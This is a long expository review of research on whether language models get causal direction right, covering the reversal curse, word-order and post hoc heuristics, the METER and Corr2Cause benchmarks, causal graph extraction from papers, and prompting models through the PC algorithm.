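Large models encounter most well-known facts many times in training, in many wordings, so the gap is much smaller than in the fine-tuning experiments. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage it came from. They asked direct questions, whose answer was the item that came later in the passage, and reverse questions, whose answer was the item that came first.

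Without reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of its stored facts when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse. Twelve of the 13 models tested did worse in reverse. This gap disappeared on multiple-choice questions, where nine models did better in reverse. The models could recognize the right answer but had trouble producing it.

Reasoning raised GPT-5's score by 12 points on direct questions and 19 on reverse ones, which narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. The researchers think reasoning mainly helps a model recall facts it has already stored. The model might do this by listing candidates and checking each in the direction it knows, as in the calculation with 30 names.

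In an earlier study, however, *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training* (2024), models that had learned sentences like "A's father is B" hardly improved when the prompt included examples of step-by-step reasoning. The models were older, and the facts had appeared in only one order, whereas a fact from Wikipedia has probably also appeared in the reverse order elsewhere. Reasoning may therefore help less with facts that few people have written about.

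### Missing causes and reversed causes

"A is B" is symmetric when it states an identity. If Daphne Barrington is the director of a certain film, then the director of that film is Daphne Barrington, and a model that fails to conclude this has missed something true. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) objects that natural-language sentences are rarely reversible. For example, saying that a mental illness is the same as a physical illness means something very different from saying that a physical illness is the same as a mental one. This objection matters a great deal for causal claims, though little for descriptions that fit exactly one person.

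The reversal curse is different from an error about causal direction. A model that has learned "smoking causes lung cancer" shows the reversal curse if it fails to produce "lung cancer can result from smoking", which restates the same fact. It makes a direction error if it accepts the false claim that lung cancer causes smoking.

The small model above shows why the curse does not lead to direction errors. Training on "smoking causes lung cancer" does not change what the model predicts after "lung cancer", so it makes the model no more likely to complete "lung cancer causes" with "smoking". False statements in the training text, like the reversed ones that Feng and colleagues gave OLMo, can cause direction errors even in a model that can reverse true statements.

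The curse also cannot easily explain why the models that Kumar and colleagues tested affirmed 36% of reversed links. Their questions named both variables, so the models did not have to recall either one. Calderon and colleagues found no disadvantage in reverse on questions that supply the answer, as these do.

Models can also have the opposite fault and reverse too much. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, trained BERT, an early model that fills in blanks, on artificial facts. Some of the relations were symmetric, like marriage, and others were not. BERT learned to reverse the symmetric ones but also reversed nearly all the others. Even after the researchers added relations with clear evidence that they ran only one way, BERT treated about 85% of the test facts as reversible.

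A model that treated "causes" like this would constantly confuse cause and effect. BERT is a type of model that largely avoids the reversal curse, so fixing the missing answers the curse produces might make false reversals more common. The experiment used a small artificial vocabulary, and Kassner and colleagues caution that the result may not hold for much larger training sets. Jeon and colleagues do not establish when the transfer they describe becomes harmful.

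### A side effect that the model cannot trace back

Suppose an invented blood-pressure drug, Zelmorin, can cause hair loss. The model's training data includes this fact many times, but always with the drug first, as in "Zelmorin can cause hair loss". A patient taking the drug asks the model what could be making her hair fall out.

The table compares how two models would answer her. One has the reversal curse, and the other makes a direction error by treating hair loss as the reason people take Zelmorin.

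| Question | Right answer | Reversal curse | Direction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can Zelmorin cause? | Hair loss | Hair loss | Not hair loss |
| What can cause hair loss? | Zelmorin, among other things | Other things only | Other things only |
| Does Zelmorin cause hair loss? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does hair loss lead people to take Zelmorin? | No | No | Yes |

Both models leave Zelmorin off the list of causes, so their answers to the patient's question don't distinguish them. Their answers will differ if she then asks whether Zelmorin might be the cause. The model with the reversal curse will answer yes and can then suggest that she ask her doctor about a different drug, while the model with the direction error will wrongly reassure her that it isn't.

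The omission also distorts the rest of the diagnosis. Suppose that among patients like her, the cause is Zelmorin in 40% of cases, a thyroid disorder in 30%, a lack of iron in 20% and stress in 10%. If the model leaves out Zelmorin and scales the other three up to total 100%, they rise to 50%, 33% and 17%. The model still has the causal direction right, since all three can cause hair loss. But each looks more likely than it is, and for 40% of these patients, none of the remedies for the listed causes will work.

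The effect applies to remedies in general, because people asking for advice usually start from the outcome. "How can I sleep better?" asks for causes of good sleep. If people mostly write about a remedy by naming it first and then saying what it does, these requests reverse the order in which the model learned the facts. The model should still find popular remedies, since they are likely to appear in both orders. The remedies it misses will tend to be obscure, which is a problem if the obvious ones have already failed. Calderon and colleagues found a similar pattern for rare facts in general. Without reasoning, Google's Gemini 3 Pro could recall 84.6% of its stored facts from the most-visited Wikipedia pages but only 63.3% from the least-visited.

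If GPT-5 did as well on drug side effects as on Wikipedia facts, then among 100 patients whose symptom was a side effect it had learned, it would miss the drug in 26 when asked what caused the symptom, or in about 7 with reasoning. The true number is probably higher, since each Wikipedia question had only one right answer and a symptom has many possible causes. Patients can largely avoid the problem by listing every drug they take. The model can then recall the effects of each one, going from drug to effect as it learned them. Pasting in the drugs' leaflets would also work, because models can reverse a fact that is in the prompt.

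Language models can fail to name a cause for reasons other than the reversal curse. *Inference to the Best Explanation in Large Language Models* (2024) reports that two models, a GPT model and Llama 2 7B, predicted the effects of everyday events more accurately than their causes. The prompt described each event and offered the possible answers, so the models did not need to recall a specific fact. The suggested explanation is that an event may have far more possible causes than effects. People show a related tendency. According to *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026), they are more confident reasoning from cause to effect than the reverse, and they expect to predict a son's height from his father's more accurately than the father's from the son's.

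The reversal curse depends on the order of the words, regardless of which thing causes the other. If a model had only seen a side effect described as "hair loss is a side effect of Zelmorin", it should be able to name the drug from the symptom but struggle to list the drug's effects.

No published study appears to have tested the reversal curse on causal statements. Berglund and colleagues left other types of relation to future work. In the closest experiment, Joshi, Saparov and colleagues (2024, *LLMs Are Prone to Fallacies in Causal Inference*) trained Llama 2 mainly on sentences about which of two events came first. They found that the model treated the event mentioned first as the cause, which is a different error from the reversal curse.

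Indirect evidence suggests that causal statements would suffer from the curse, because other one-way relations do. Parenthood is one such relation, and models have trouble getting from the parent to the child. Coda-Forno and colleagues also used invented comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon", and models trained with ordinary next-word prediction gave almost no correct answers in reverse.

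Researchers could test this directly at little expense. They could invent 100 drugs and 100 symptoms, pair each drug with a symptom it causes, and fine-tune a model on the pairs, half written with the drug first and half with the symptom first. They could then ask what each drug causes, what causes each symptom, and whether each symptom leads people to take the drug. If the reversal curse applies, the model should fail one of the first two questions for each pair, depending on the order it read, and correctly answer no to the third.

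## Mistaking word order or time order for cause

Written accounts often give the order of two events but not whether one caused the other. A site log might record an inspection on Monday and an accident on Tuesday, with no claim that the inspection caused the accident. A model trained on many such logs might still come to treat inspections as a cause of accidents.

Word order could mislead the model, since a writer can name either the cause or the effect first. Time order could also mislead it into the post hoc fallacy, which is assuming that one event caused another just because it came first.

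### Training on numbered events

Joshi and colleagues looked for both mistakes in Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. They invented 100 events, named "event1" to "event100" so that the model would have no prior information about them, and drew a causal graph linking some of them. They then generated 40,000 short passages consistent with the graph and used most of the passages to fine-tune the version with 7 billion parameters. In the main experiment, the passages gave only the time order of events, as in "event7 preceded event28".

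To find out what the model had concluded about two events X and Y, the researchers measured how probable it found sentences expressing each of five relations:

- X causes Y
- Y causes X
- X does not cause Y
- Y does not cause X
- there is no causal relation between X and Y

Some of these relations can be true together, so each test compared a set of relations in which exactly one had to be true. Most tests compared "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "no causal relation", so random guessing would be right 33.3% of the time. Others compared a claim with its denial, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

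In the word-order test, one model was trained only on sentences that named the earlier event first, and another only on sentences that named the later event first. X was a direct cause of Y in every test pair. The table shows how often each model picked the true link.

| Training sentences | Tested as "X causes Y" | Tested as "Y is caused by X" |
|---|---|---|
| "X happened before Y" | 92.59% | 1.85% |
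| "Y happened after X" | 0% | 100% |

Each model chose whichever test sentence kept the events in the order used in training. After training on "X happened before Y", the model would choose "X is caused by Y", which is a direction error. Joshi and colleagues call this the position heuristic. A model that had learned what the sentences mean would have scored about the same in all four cells, because the two training sentences mean the same thing and so do the two test sentences.

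The scoring method helps explain the result. The researchers compared the probabilities of the last word, which was always the number of the second event. A model trained on "event7 happened before event28" has learned that event28 tends to follow event7 in a sentence, so it predicts event28 after both "event7 causes" and "event7 is caused by". Because of the reversal curse, it has not learned to predict event7 after event28. When the researchers replaced the causal wording with phrases such as "is related to", the scores in the top row hardly changed, at 98.14% and 0.92%.

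The 1.85% is less alarming than it seems because the researchers measured which event the model predicted would come next, rather than asking it a question and letting it work out a reply. A model that writes out its reasoning has more chance to use the meaning of "before".

Ordinary text gives models some basis for learning to treat the first-named thing as the cause. Joshi and colleagues searched the Pile, a large public collection of training text, for 40 well-known causal relations, such as smoking causing cancer. When the cause and effect appeared close together, the cause came first 60.77% of the time. A model that always followed this heuristic would do better than chance but get the direction wrong in about 39% of these passages.

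Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters relied on word order just as the smallest one did. Varying the training text worked better than increasing model size, and the gap between the two test wordings shrank when a tenth of the training sentences used the other order. Real training text usually describes a causal relation in both orders, so the heuristic should matter most for relations that writers nearly always describe in the same order.

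### From "before" to "because"

When the training sentences came in mixed order, Llama 2 did learn something from their meaning. It correctly inferred from "X came before Y" that Y does not cause X for 76.85% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

But the model also inferred that X causes Y, which the evidence did not support. Given a choice between "X causes Y" and "X does not cause Y", the smallest model chose the first for 71.29% of pairs. When the options were "X causes Y", "Y causes X" and "no causal relation", models of all three sizes chose "X causes Y" more often than the 33.3% expected by chance, and the larger models did so more often than the smaller ones.

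The two mistakes can lead to different conclusions about the same pair of events:

| What the text says | Judging by word order | Judging by time order | What actually follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| The inspection came before the accident | The inspection caused the accident | The inspection caused the accident | The accident did not cause the inspection |
| The accident came after the inspection | The accident caused the inspection | The inspection caused the accident | The accident did not cause the inspection |

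A model that infers cause from word order can reverse cause and effect. Using time order avoids this error if the model has the times right, because an effect does not come before its cause. However, the model can then infer a causal link between events that merely happened one after the other.

Time order is still some evidence of causation. Suppose that for two events picked from a log there is a 10% chance that X caused Y, a 10% chance that Y caused X, and an 80% chance that neither caused the other. Suppose also that unconnected events are equally likely to happen in either order. Learning that X came first rules out Y as the cause, along with half of the unconnected cases:

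P(X caused Y, given that X came first) = 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2.

The probability has doubled, but four out of five such pairs are still unconnected. The doubling holds for any starting probability, not just 10%, as long as the two directions were equally likely to begin with. A model that reads "before" as "causes" treats this modest evidence as proof.

Joshi and colleagues corrected the fallacy with more training. They added explicit causal statements to the passages, such as "event10 can cause event12" and "event6 does not cause event8". For pairs without such a statement, the model then chose "no causal relation" more often than "X causes Y".

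The scoring of these tests is odd because X caused Y in every test pair. The answers counted as post hoc errors were therefore true, and the corrected model's more cautious answers were false. The experiment shows that Llama 2 drew a conclusion its evidence did not support, but measuring how often this leads to false answers would require pairs in which the earlier event was not a cause. The model also had no way to answer that time order alone cannot show whether X caused Y.

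Llama 2 did worse with evidence that would have justified a causal conclusion. Another experiment trained the models on passages stating, in effect, that Y would not have happened without X, given that Y had no other causes. This comes close to saying that X causes Y. The smallest model then found the true link in 28.70% of pairs, slightly below chance, and the larger models did no better than guessing.

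Models may learn to read time order as cause because writers often use it to imply cause. *Identifying economic narratives in large text corpora* (2025) notes that authors often suggest a causal relation by saying when things happened. Someone who writes "after the bank raised interest rates, house prices fell" probably means that the higher rates were responsible, so a model that reads the sentence as causal has interpreted it as the writer intended. The same reading is a mistake when the text is a bare record, such as a site log, where the order of events isn't meant to imply cause.

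Models have improved greatly since Llama 2, but word order still seems to affect how well recent ones follow a story. *Evaluating Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models how pairs of events in narratives related in time. All four were less accurate when the story mentioned the later event first. Accuracy fell from 43.6% to 28.2% for OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna and from 45.0% to 21.4% for a Gemini model. On those pairs, about three quarters of the wrong answers from GPT-6-Luna, Gemini and DeepSeek put the events in the order they were mentioned.

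The cause of the drop is uncertain. A statistical check found no significant effect of the order in which the story told the events, but it could not have detected one. It also controlled for the right answer, which always matched the order in which the question listed the events. The order of that list seems to have affected Gemini more than the order of the story did. The study concerned time rather than causation, but a model that misreads which event came first, and then assumes that the earlier one was the cause, will get the causal direction wrong.

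### When the text states the direction

A user who asks for advice may paste in a report that describes what caused what. The model then has to identify the causal direction correctly, regardless of word order.

Antonucci, Piqué and Zaffalon (2023), in *Zero-shot Causal Graph Extrapolation from Text via LLMs*, tested this with 1,003 causal sentences, such as "The infection came from a wound," from an older language-processing competition. They marked two words in each sentence and asked OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo whether the first caused the second, the second caused the first, or neither. They told the model to use only the information in the text.

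GPT-4 Turbo denied any causal relation in five sentences. It got the direction right in about 99% of the other 998 and wrong in 13, though some of the 13 may be mistakes in the competition's labels. The model was no less accurate when a sentence named the effect first. It was right in 650 of those 657 sentences (98.9%) and in 335 of the 341 that named the cause first (98.2%).

The effect came first in two thirds of these sentences, but the cause usually came first in the Pile. Neither count comes from a random sample of English, so it is unclear how strongly ordinary writing favours one order.

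Word order did matter in a harder test. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support*, rewrote each text in two versions, one with the cause first and one with the effect first. They also added irrelevant information and intermediate events. They tested how well six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, could detect true causal relations and reject false ones. Some models did markedly worse when the effect came first, especially when the text used phrases like "stem from" or "pave the way for" instead of plainer ones like "because" or "caused by".

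The paper gives these results only as a chart, without saying how many texts the researchers used. It also measured whether models detected a causal relation, so a drop doesn't necessarily mean that they reversed cause and effect. Even so, the two studies are compatible. Antonucci and colleagues used single sentences with the relevant words marked, and word order probably matters more in longer texts with vaguer causal language.

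Wu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect trouble. Next-word prediction breaks the probability of a text into a product:

P(text) = P(word 1) × P(word 2 | word 1) × P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) × …

In a causal graph without feedback loops, the probability of a set of events is the product of each event's probability given its direct causes. If rain wets the ground and wet ground makes people walk carefully, then careful walking depends on the rain only through the wet ground. A language model that has read about both the rain and the wet ground will still use the word "rain" to predict what people do. Wu and colleagues conclude that models have no theoretical basis for identifying causes.

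This argument gives a reason why word order might interfere, but it doesn't show that models can never overcome the interference. The first product describes words and the second describes events, and a model can predict words well only by keeping track of the events they describe. After "the infection came from a wound, so the nurse cleaned the", the best guess for the next word is "wound". Representing the wound as the cause, even though the sentence mentions the infection first, helps a model make that guess reliably in new sentences. GPT-4 Turbo's 99% shows that training on word prediction can produce a model that identifies stated causal directions well.

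Distance between cause and effect seems to be a more serious obstacle. When Wu and colleagues inserted more words or more events between a cause and its effect, all six models missed more true relations and reported more false ones. The false ones mostly linked the effect to something mentioned nearby. One example text begins with heavy snowfall, then describes street cleaning, changed bus routes and pedestrians walking carefully, and ends with a traffic jam. Wu and colleagues expect a model to wrongly identify the pedestrians as the cause of the jam.

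### Counting reversals in METER

Unlike these studies, *METER* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measures how often a model chooses a reversed causal claim when other wrong answers are also available. The test contains 4,145 passages, mostly from news articles and Wikipedia, with three questions about each. One asks for a cause or effect given in the passage, another what would follow from a new action, and the third what would have happened if some past event had been different. These correspond roughly to Pearl's three levels.

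Every question has one right option and four wrong ones, each wrong in a different way:

- it contradicts the passage or the question
- it adds something that the passage does not support
- it reports a true but irrelevant fact from the passage
- it reverses cause and effect

The researchers also wanted models to get the causal direction from the passage, not from general knowledge. They gave three strong models each cause and effect without the passage, and kept only the pairs for which all three found no causal link.

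The table shows accuracy when the prompt contained no worked examples. The human scores are averages for five students who answered a sample of 100.

| | Cause or effect in the passage | Result of an action | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 95.8% | 92.8% | 91.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 81.9% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5 | 93.0% | 82.2% | 72.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 78.1% | 70.5% |
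| Qwen3-4B | 87.0% | 53.5% | 43.3% |

The best models tested, all from 2025, came close to humans at finding a stated cause or effect, but they were about 11 points behind on questions about actions and 18 points behind on questions about altered pasts. Qwen3-4B, a small 4-billion-parameter model, found stated causes nearly as well as the large models but did much worse on the other questions.

Few of the mistakes were reversals. Gemini 3 Flash got 953 of the 4,145 questions about actions wrong, and it chose the reversed option in 14.6% of those cases. That is about 139 reversals, or 3.4% of all the questions. (The study's accuracy figures imply slightly fewer mistakes, which would make it 3.2%.) One in four wrong options was reversed, so a model that picked among them at random would choose the reversed one in 25% of its mistakes. With the same number of mistakes, that would be 5.7% of all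 the questions. Gemini 3 Flash therefore chose reversed options less often, on average, than the other kinds of wrong answer.

The same calculation for the other questions gives similarly low rates:

| | Cause or effect in the passage | Result of an action | What would have happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash: reversals among mistakes | 13.6% | 14.6% | 6.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash: reversals among all questions | 1.4% | 3.4% | 2.3% |
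| Qwen3-4B: reversals among mistakes | 16.7% | 12.7% | 5.2% |
| Qwen3-4B: reversals among all questions | 2.2% | 6.3% | 3.1% |

When asked about actions, both models' most common mistake was choosing something the passage did not support. This accounted for 46% of Gemini 3 Flash's mistakes, three times as many as reversals.

These rates may understate the risk when models give advice, because some of the reversed options are easy to reject. One passage concerns Cyprus in 1196, where new Catholic bishops had seized the income of the Greek Orthodox ones. The question is what will happen if the Pope orders the Catholic bishops to share it. In the reversed option, a successful appeal by the Orthodox bishops causes the Pope to give the order. A reader can reject this without knowing anything about medieval Cyprus, because it gives a cause of the order instead of a consequence. Advice such as "cut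 inspections to have fewer incidents" is harder to reject because it does name a consequence of an action.

The answer key also contains at least one direction error. The Cyprus passage says that Aimery may have become king in the spring of 1196, "because" the Pope called him king in a letter that December. The letter is the historian's evidence for the date and cannot have caused something that happened months earlier. Yet METER marks the Pope's letter as the correct answer to why Aimery took the title in the spring. The option it labels as a causal reversal says that Aimery's taking the title led the Pope to call him king, which is the more plausible direction. Three annotators checked each question, so such errors may be rare, but there are so few reversals to count that even a few errors would affect the rates.

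### When pointing to the evidence backfires

Li and colleagues also tested whether it helps to show three small models (Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B) where to look. For 500 passages, they marked the parts needed to answer the questions and added these to the prompt.

Accuracy rose by 0.4 to 2.6 percentage points for every model and every type of question. But reversals also rose in all nine cases, from 164 to 238 in total, or from 3.6% to 5.3% of the 4,500 answers. Accuracy still improved because the models made fewer mistakes of other kinds.

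Li and colleagues suggest that the added evidence drew the models' attention to certain events without clarifying their causal order. A reversed option looks similar to the evidence because it mentions the same events. *CLEAR-3K* (2025) offers some support for this explanation. It found that models tend to judge that one statement explains another when they share words or concepts, whether or not they are causally related. Larger models were better at recognising real explanations but were also more easily misled by this overlap. The effect that Li and colleagues found might therefore persist in large models, though they did not test this.

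Highlighting the key sentences is probably still worthwhile when pasting a report into a chatbot, because it reduced mistakes overall. It would be sensible to check separately that the answer gets the causal direction right.

Another experiment suggests that Qwen3-4B makes little use of the relevant part of a passage when it predicts what an action would do. Li and colleagues blocked information from passing from that part to the answer options during the model's first 24 layers. The model's accuracy in finding a stated cause or effect fell from 82.7% to 57.9%, but its accuracy on questions about actions stayed at about 53%.

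This could lead to bad advice even when the model doesn't reverse cause and effect. Suppose a manager explains that, unlike at most firms, inspectors come to this one on fixed dates regardless of incidents. A model that ignores the explanation will answer as if the firm were typical. The experiment covered only one small model, and Li and colleagues could not examine the inner workings of GPT-5 or Gemini in the same way.

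### Extracting causal graphs from whole papers

Advice often depends on many causal relations spread across a long document. In a first attempt to extract such relations, Antonucci and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo read the abstracts of 20 medical papers, then asked it about every pair of diseases, treatments and symptoms it had found. It recovered about 97% of the causal links that experts had marked, but about 26% of the links it reported were not among the experts'. Antonucci and colleagues suspect that many of these extra links were indirect effects that the model reported as direct.

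The model never output both that A causes B and that B causes A. It sometimes produced longer cycles, but the experts' graphs contained none, so at least one link in each cycle was wrong.

Saklad, Chadha and colleagues (2025) set a much harder task in *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* They collected 292 academic papers that each contained a diagram of causes and effects, with 25 variables and 37 links on average. They removed the diagrams and any explicit descriptions of them, then asked ten models to reconstruct each diagram from the rest of the paper. They told the models only how many variables each diagram contained. Another model, DeepSeek v3.2, compared the reconstructions with the original diagrams.

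All ten models did poorly. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, scored 0.535 on a scale where 1 means finding every variable and link and adding no wrong ones. Giving the models the variable names barely helped, so the main difficulty was working out which variables were linked. Scores were about twice as high for papers that mentioned nearly all of the variables as for those that left the most out.

Reversed links were rare, making up between 0.5% and 1.1% of all the links the models produced. Most of the models' links did not match the diagram at all, so a fairer measure leaves those out. Among links between variables that the diagram also connects, between 2.2% and 4.5% ran the wrong way, depending on the model.

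For every 100 links that Claude Opus 4.5 produced, about 33 matched the diagram, and only one of those was reversed. About 55 more had some support in the paper but were not in the diagram, and about 12 had no support at all. The 55 may still be correct, because a paper can discuss causal relations that are missing from its diagram. Omissions are a bigger concern for anyone seeking advice. By a strict count, Claude Opus 4.5 found only 28% of the links in the average diagram, so it would often fail to mention something the authors considered a cause.

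These reversal rates are far below the 36% of reversed links that Kumar and colleagues' models affirmed when given only variable names. The figures are not directly comparable, because the models differ in size and Saklad and colleagues let theirs choose which links to report, so a model may have left out uncertain links. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that models get the direction right much more reliably when a text gives it.

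A reversed link is not always an error, either. About 90% of the diagrams contained feedback loops. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Through Implicit Causal Chain Discovery in Climate Discourse* (2025) describes a similar case. Pollution can harm trees, and the loss of trees can lead to pollution by letting soil erode and wash into rivers. A test that accepted only one direction would mark a model wrong for giving the other, even though planting trees could reduce pollution and cutting pollution could protect trees.

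## Working out causal direction from correlations

Sometimes nobody has written down the causal direction, and a model has only a list of which variables correlate. With two variables, that is often not enough to work out the direction. The spreadsheet of incidents and inspections fits both directions equally well, no matter how many rows it has. A third variable can settle the direction, but only if the correlations among the three form the right pattern.

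### How a third variable can fix a direction

Suppose A and B each have a direct link with C but not with each other. The arrows can run in four ways.

| Causal graph | A and B across all cases | A and B among cases with the same C |
|---|---|---|
| A → C → B | Correlated | Independent |
| A ← C ← B | Correlated | Independent |
| A ← C → B | Correlated | Independent |
| A → C ← B | Independent | Correlated |

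The last row matches the mechanic's example of the battery and the starter. If A and B are independent and each correlates with C, only this graph fits, so A and B must both cause C. If A and B correlate but become independent once we know C, the other three graphs all fit. C may then be a cause or an effect of A, and the correlations do not justify drawing any arrow.

Both patterns can occur in the firm from the first section. Its number of inspections was R = 2I + N, where I is the number of incidents and N is the visits that head office adds or drops for unrelated reasons. Suppose head office also keeps a record of N. The correlations are then:

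- incidents and unrelated visits: 0
- incidents and inspections: 0.89
- unrelated visits and inspections: 0.45

Inspections correlate with both incidents and unrelated visits, but incidents and unrelated visits are independent of each other, so incidents must cause inspections. If inspections caused incidents, sites with more unrelated visits would have more incidents, and they don't.

A different column might not help at all. Suppose the firm records hours of paperwork instead, with P = R + e, where e is independent noise with variance 5. Paperwork then has a correlation of 0.89 with inspections and 0.8 with incidents. Since 0.8 is the product of the other two correlations (0.894 × 0.894), incidents and paperwork are independent among sites with the same number of inspections. Three graphs fit:

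- incidents → inspections → paperwork
- incidents ← inspections ← paperwork
- incidents ← inspections → paperwork

Cancelling inspections doesn't affect incidents in the first graph but does in the other two, so the manager still doesn't know what to do.

Two graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independencies. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2023) explains that this is the case when the graphs link the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders, counting only colliders whose two causes have no direct link. For six variables, the researchers found 5,984 distinct graphs in 2,207 equivalence classes, or about 2.7 per class.

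Inferring directions this way requires assuming, among other things, that there are no hidden common causes. If a busy season raises both incidents and inspections, the two will correlate even if neither causes the other, and the unrelated visits will still be independent of incidents. The manager would then be wrong to conclude that incidents cause inspections, but could still rule out that inspections cause incidents, because if they did, the unrelated visits would be correlated with more incidents.

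Another assumption, called faithfulness, is that no independence arises by coincidence. Exercise burns energy but also increases appetite. If the two effects on weight cancelled exactly, exercise and weight would be independent even though exercise affects weight. The method also assumes no feedback loops.

Other assumptions can sometimes reveal the causal direction from two variables alone. *Inferring Causal Relations between Two Sequences of Events with Language Models* (2026) applies a related idea to sequences of events, such as a patient's medical history, using a language model to estimate the probabilities. The paper reports that this method works with a single pair of sequences, whereas older methods need many observations.

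### The Corr2Cause test

Jin and colleagues built Corr2Cause to test whether language models can make such inferences. They generated every distinct causal graph with two to six variables, worked out which independencies each one implies, and grouped the graphs that imply the same ones. Each test item lists the correlations and independencies in words, followed by a claim about two of the variables. The claim may be that one causes the other, directly or indirectly, or that they share a cause or an effect. It counts as valid only if it is true in every graph in the group.

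The variables are just letters, so world knowledge can't help a model. The items also specify a closed system, which rules out hidden causes. In this format, the premise of the paperwork example would be that A, B and C all correlate and that A and B are independent given C. The claim "A directly causes C" would be invalid because it is true in only one of the three graphs. Every claim about a two-variable system is invalid because a single correlation doesn't determine which variable causes the other.

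Only 18.6% of the 207,972 claims are valid, so accuracy is a poor measure. Rejecting every claim in the test set gives an accuracy of about 85%. Jin and colleagues therefore use the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of accepted claims that are valid) and recall (the share of valid claims that the model accepts):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Rejecting everything scores 0. Accepting everything gives a precision of 15.2% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 26.4.

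None of the 17 models they tested did much better than that. GPT-4 scored 29.1, and only about a fifth of the claims it accepted were valid. The highest score was 33.4, from BART MNLI, a small model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Jin and colleagues compare these scores with 20.4 for random guessing, which makes the scores look better than they are.

Fine-tuning on Corr2Cause seemed to solve the problem. But the researchers then renamed the variables in the test items (A, B, C became Z, Y, X) or reworded the claims, neither of which should matter.

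| Fine-tuned model | F1, original items | F1, variables renamed | F1, claims reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large MNLI | 94.7 | 67.9 | 55.5 |
| GPT-2 Large | 94.3 | 32.0 | 56.0 |
| LLaMA-7B | 92.0 | 53.9 | 56.4 |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 85.5 | 47.0 | 65.0 |

A valid inference doesn't depend on which letters stand for the variables, so the models had largely learned patterns in the wording. With renamed variables, the best model's main error was missing valid claims. For one type of claim about indirect causes, its precision was still 91%, but its recall fell to 30%.

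Corr2Cause tests whether a model can tell when correlations justify a causal claim, which good advice requires. But its scores don't show how often a model reverses cause and effect. In the paperwork example, a model that accepts "A directly causes C" has made a claim the correlations don't justify, even if the direction is right. The test also provides a complete and correct list of independencies, which people asking for advice almost never have.

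### Splitting the problem into steps

Statisticians have a standard procedure for this task, the PC algorithm. Applied to all four of the firm's columns (incidents, unrelated visits, inspections and paperwork), it works as follows:

1. Link every pair of variables, then remove the link between any two that are independent, either overall or among cases that share the values of other variables. Here, only the links from inspections to each of the other three remain.
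2. Look for colliders. Incidents and unrelated visits are independent overall, so both arrows must point to inspections.
3. Draw any other arrow whose direction is now forced. If paperwork caused inspections, it would be independent of incidents, but the two correlate. The arrow must run from inspections to paperwork.
4. Check whether the claim holds in every graph that is still possible.

Only one graph is left. The record of unrelated visits has settled the direction between inspections and paperwork as well.

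In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led models through the algorithm with a fixed series of questions, adding each answer to the next prompt. This improved the Corr2Cause scores of five models, and the results held up when the researchers renamed the variables or reworded the claims.

In *Causal Reasoning in Pieces*, Kadziolka and Salehkaleybar (2025) tried a similar approach with reasoning models, either putting all four steps in one prompt or giving each step its own prompt.

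| Model | F1, one prompt | F1, four prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, 70-billion-parameter version | 48.6 | 65.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1, full size | 64.6 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI o3-mini | 66.3 | 83.8 |

Even the single prompt outlined the PC algorithm, so the middle column overstates how well these models would do unaided. In *Structured Thinking Matters* (Sun, Nogueira and Silva, 2025), the reasoning model Qwen3-32B scored 32.7 when asked for a plain yes or no, and 48.3 when asked to write out a graph of the correlations first.

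With four prompts, 91% of the claims that o3-mini accepted were valid, and it accepted 78% of the valid ones. It found the links and colliders almost perfectly, and its score was still 95 after the third step. Most of the loss came in the last step, where it had to decide whether the claim held in every remaining graph. A user could therefore get a correct graph from a model but a wrong answer about what the graph implies.

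These are large improvements on GPT-4, but Corr2Cause has been public since 2023, so the models' training data may include similar items. All of the models are well behind the best ones of late 2026.

### An argument that ordinary training cannot work

Roy and Parbhoo (2026) argue in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that the failures on Corr2Cause are fundamental. They say a model cannot reliably distinguish causal graphs that produce nearly identical data, whether it learns from fine-tuning, preferences between answers, or examples in its prompt.

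Their proof treats a model as giving each possible answer a score, which is a weighted sum of features of the text. It assumes that training changes the weights but leaves the features essentially fixed, and that the weights have a total size of at most B. If two texts have a similarity of 1 − δ, Roy and Parbhoo conclude that their scores can differ by at most

B × κ × √(2δ),

where κ is the maximum size of the features. The list of correlations grows roughly with the square of the number of variables, d, while the part that distinguishes a right answer from a wrong one stays short. So δ shrinks in proportion to 1/d², and the limit on the difference in scores shrinks in proportion to 1/d.

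For example, let B = 10, κ = 1 and δ = 1/d². The limit is 2.4 with six variables and 0.6 with 24. If a reliable answer requires a difference of 1, the model can answer reliably with six variables but not with 24.

The proof has a gap, because two texts can count as perfectly similar and still get different scores if the features of one are larger overall. The inequality does hold when the features of both texts are the same size, but then it applies to any yes-or-no question at the end of a long text, not just causal ones, because the text followed by "yes" is almost identical to the text followed by "no". As a report got longer, a model with this limitation would gradually lose the ability to tell whether the report mentions Paris. Language models answer such questions routinely, so the theorem's assumptions can't describe them well. Roy and Parbhoo themselves note that the theorem doesn't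 cover networks whose features change during training.

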